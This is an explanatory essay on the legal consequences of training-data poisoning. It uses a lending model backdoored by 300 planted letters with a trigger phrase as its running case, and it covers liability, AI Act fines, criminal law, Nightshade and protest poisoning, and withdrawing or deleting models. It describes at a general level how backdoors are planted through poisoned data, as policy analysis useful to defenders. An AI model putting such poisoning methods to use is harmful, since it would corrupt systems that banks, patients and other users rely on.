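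LegiScan's *US SB4230* (2024) records only one action on the Senate bill, its referral to the Commerce Committee. A September 2024 version, in AGORA's *Secure A.I. Act* (2024), would have banned employers from retaliating against staff and contractors who reported incidents. That protection might have mattered more than the database, since the engineer who found the phrase could then have reported it without the company's consent. AGORA marks the proposal as defunct. A related bill, in AGORA's *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, directed NIST only to study whether voluntary reporting was needed while it updated its vulnerability database.

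### Who pays

So far, the main loss is the cost of finding the backdoor and replacing the model. Whether the company can recover this from the broker depends mostly on their contract. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Legal perspectives on AI data poisoning* advises buyers to ask for warranties of data integrity, audit rights, deadlines for reporting incidents and an explicit allocation of liability. A warranty can be much more useful than a certificate that the data contained nothing known to be compromised, because the broker would be responsible even if it didn't know about the letters. But the contract may also limit the broker's liability. If the limit is the dataset's price of €20,000, the company would have to bear most of a €500,000 retraining bill. If the dataset was free, the company would probably recover nothing.

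The banks could make similar claims against the company under their own contracts. If a bank kept using the model after a warning, its claim for later losses would be much weaker.

If somebody is injured, the EU's new Product Liability Directive may apply. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If a poisoned tumour detector misses a patient's cancer, for example, the patient could claim from the manufacturer even if a hospital technician planted the backdoor.

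The directive explicitly provides that a third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. The manufacturer must compensate the patient in full and may then try to recover the money from the technician. This seems fair to the patient, who had no means of checking the training data and may never learn who altered it.

The manufacturer has a defence if the defect was impossible to discover with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Manufacturers will probably raise this defence, since no method can rule out a backdoor in a large model. It should fail where a simple check would have found the defect, such as asking another radiologist to reread the scans. Countries can restrict the defence. Where the technical evidence is too complex for a patient to prove the defect or its effect, a court may presume them, though the patient must still show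 that they are likely.

A dataset supplier's position is less certain. The directive makes the maker of a defective component liable, and a component can be intangible, so the developer of a poisoned base model could be liable alongside the manufacturer. But under one of the directive's recitals, information is not a product, and a broker would argue that letters or scans are only information. The hospital is not normally liable under the directive unless it substantially modified the software, though a patient might sue it for negligence under national law.

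The directive helps little with lending, because it covers death, injury, and damage to private property and data, but not purely financial losses, and companies cannot claim under it. Neither a rejected applicant nor a bank with a bad loan could use it. They would have to rely on contracts, discrimination law, data protection law or negligence. In 2025 the Commission abandoned a separate proposal that would have made negligence claims about AI easier to prove.

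### Fines under the AI Act

A provider that breaches its duties for high-risk systems faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the limit is €60 million. Small and medium-sized companies face the lower of the two figures, so one with a turnover of €40 million could pay at most €1.2 million. The Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to the same €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher, but only for intentional or negligent breaches. The penalties of up to €35 million or 7% that Penningtons Manches Cooper mentions are for prohibited uses of AI, which do not include failing to stop poisoning.

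Having a poisoned model is not in itself a breach. The authority would have to show, for example, that the company's measures were inadequate or that it failed to act on what it knew. When setting the fine, the authority considers whether the company was negligent, what it did to limit the harm, and whether the company itself reported the breach. The last factor gives the lending company some reason to report even if no duty clearly applies. Giving an authority incorrect or misleading information carries a separate fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

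### Whether publishing poison is a crime

Anyone who broke into the broker's computers to add the 300 letters almost certainly committed a crime in the United States and the United Kingdom. The harder case is someone who publishes misleading text or altered images on their own website and waits for a crawler to collect them.

In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to knowingly transmit information or code and thereby intentionally damage a computer without authorisation. Damage includes any impairment to the integrity of data, a program or a system. A prosecutor could argue that a backdoor impairs the integrity of a model. The publisher of a poisoned web page could answer that they sent nothing to the developer, whose own crawler requested the page, and that the developer chose to train on it. They could also invoke the constitutional protection of free speech.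 The prosecutor would have a stronger case against someone who sent poisoned letters directly to the broker to compromise a particular model.

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 may reach further. Section 3 covers people who knowingly commit an unauthorised act in relation to a computer, even if they are only reckless about impairing a program or the reliability of data. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager had sent his former employer millions of emails. The court held that a company which accepts email does not consent to messages sent to disrupt its system. A prosecutor might similarly argue that a developer who crawls the web does not consent to receiving poisoned data.

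The analogy is weak, though, because Lennon sent the messages, whereas a crawler comes to the website uninvited. If the law treated every misleading page as an unauthorised act against any computer that might copy it, it could criminalise satirists and novelists. Courts would have to rely mainly on intention to distinguish them from attackers, and prosecutors would often find it hard to prove. It would be easier to prove against a protester who had announced a plan to break chatbots.

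### Artists and protesters

Nightshade, a free tool from researchers at the University of Chicago, changes images in ways that people barely notice but that mislead models trained on them. In the researchers' own tests, fewer than 100 treated images could distort what an image generator produced for one prompt. They intended Nightshade to deter companies from scraping the work of artists who have asked them not to.

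The artists' case is strong, though limited. They alter only their own pictures, human viewers lose very little, and a developer can avoid the harm by leaving the pictures alone or paying for clean copies. An artist who labels the treated images has a stronger case, because a developer who takes them anyway can hardly claim to have been deceived. The label would also make the images easier to filter out, but that should suit an artist who only wants to keep their work out of a model.

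The people who use a model did not scrape its training data. A small developer might also get the images from a curator who has removed the label. Harm to these people is easier to justify if it is limited to poor pictures in one style than if it affects medical or financial decisions.

That is the main objection to the broader protest movement that TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes. Some supporters want to flood the internet with misleading material to make future models less useful, hoping to discourage companies from scraping creative work. TechRadar sympathises with their frustration but worries about systems in hospitals, banks and government agencies, which often train on narrower data with fewer checks. The article offers no evidence that protesters' material has reached these systems, so the danger is plausible but unproven.

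False text also differs from a treated picture in that people may read and believe it, whether or not a model ever trains on it. It is also unlikely to achieve the movement's main aim. Making a commercial chatbot useless would take a great deal of poison, because clean data dilutes general damage and developers filter what they collect. A narrow false claim on an obscure subject would be more likely to get through, but it would do little to punish the company and would more likely harm someone looking for information on that subject.

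### Withdrawing, retraining or deleting the model

The lending company should first stop the banks from using the model. In the AI Act, withdrawal means keeping a system from reaching new customers, while recall means getting it back from existing ones or disabling it. The company needs both, because withdrawal alone would leave the backdoored model in use at 20 banks. For general-purpose models, the Commission can request withdrawal or recall. If a model's weights are public, neither measure would reach the copies people had already downloaded.

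Withdrawal and recall prevent harm quickly, but the banks still need a lending model. Penningtons Manches Cooper notes that repairing poisoned models often means retraining rather than patching. The amount of retraining depends on when the poison entered. If the company fine-tuned an existing model on the letters and kept a copy of the original, it can discard everything it bought from the broker and fine-tune that copy again on the remaining data. If the poison had entered during pretraining, the company might have to repeat weeks of training on thousands of processors.

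Removing only the 300 letters would be cheaper but riskier, since whoever planted them may have planted others with a different phrase. The company would need to test the new model with the known phrase, and every bank that had fine-tuned the old model would have to fine-tune the new one. A developer without records of which data went into which version could not be sure that any copy was clean.

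Authorities could also order the company to delete the model. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has obtained such orders in privacy cases, mostly through settlements, on the grounds that a company should not keep the benefit of data it had no right to use. In 2021 it required Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, to delete facial recognition models built with users' photos. In 2022 it required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to delete algorithms built with data collected from children without their parents' consent.

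That reasoning doesn't suit the lending company, which bought the letters in good faith and gained nothing from the poison. In a privacy case, keeping the model may continue the wrong, but a backdoor does harm only when somebody runs the model, so disabling the model is enough to protect the banks' customers. Deleting it would also destroy evidence that investigators might need to find other triggers, or that a patient injured by a similar model might need to prove a claim. Where Article 73 of the AI Act applies, a provider must tell the authorities before altering a system in ways that could affect the investigation.

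The FTC's 2023 case against Rite Aid is a closer precedent. The pharmacy chain used facial recognition that wrongly identified shoppers as likely thieves, and the FTC alleged that the company had failed to test the system's accuracy or control the quality of its images. The order required Rite Aid to delete the images and any models built from them. A similar order could fit a developer that ignored warnings of poisoning or told customers it had checked data when it had not, and it would fit even better if the developer had planted a backdoor itself.

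If a developer was itself deceived, a regulator could order it to disable every affected version of its model, keep one sealed copy for investigators, and retrain from a version that predates the suspect data. The developer could delete the sealed copy once the investigation and any claims were over. If nobody can establish which versions are clean, the regulator may have to keep the whole family of models out of use.
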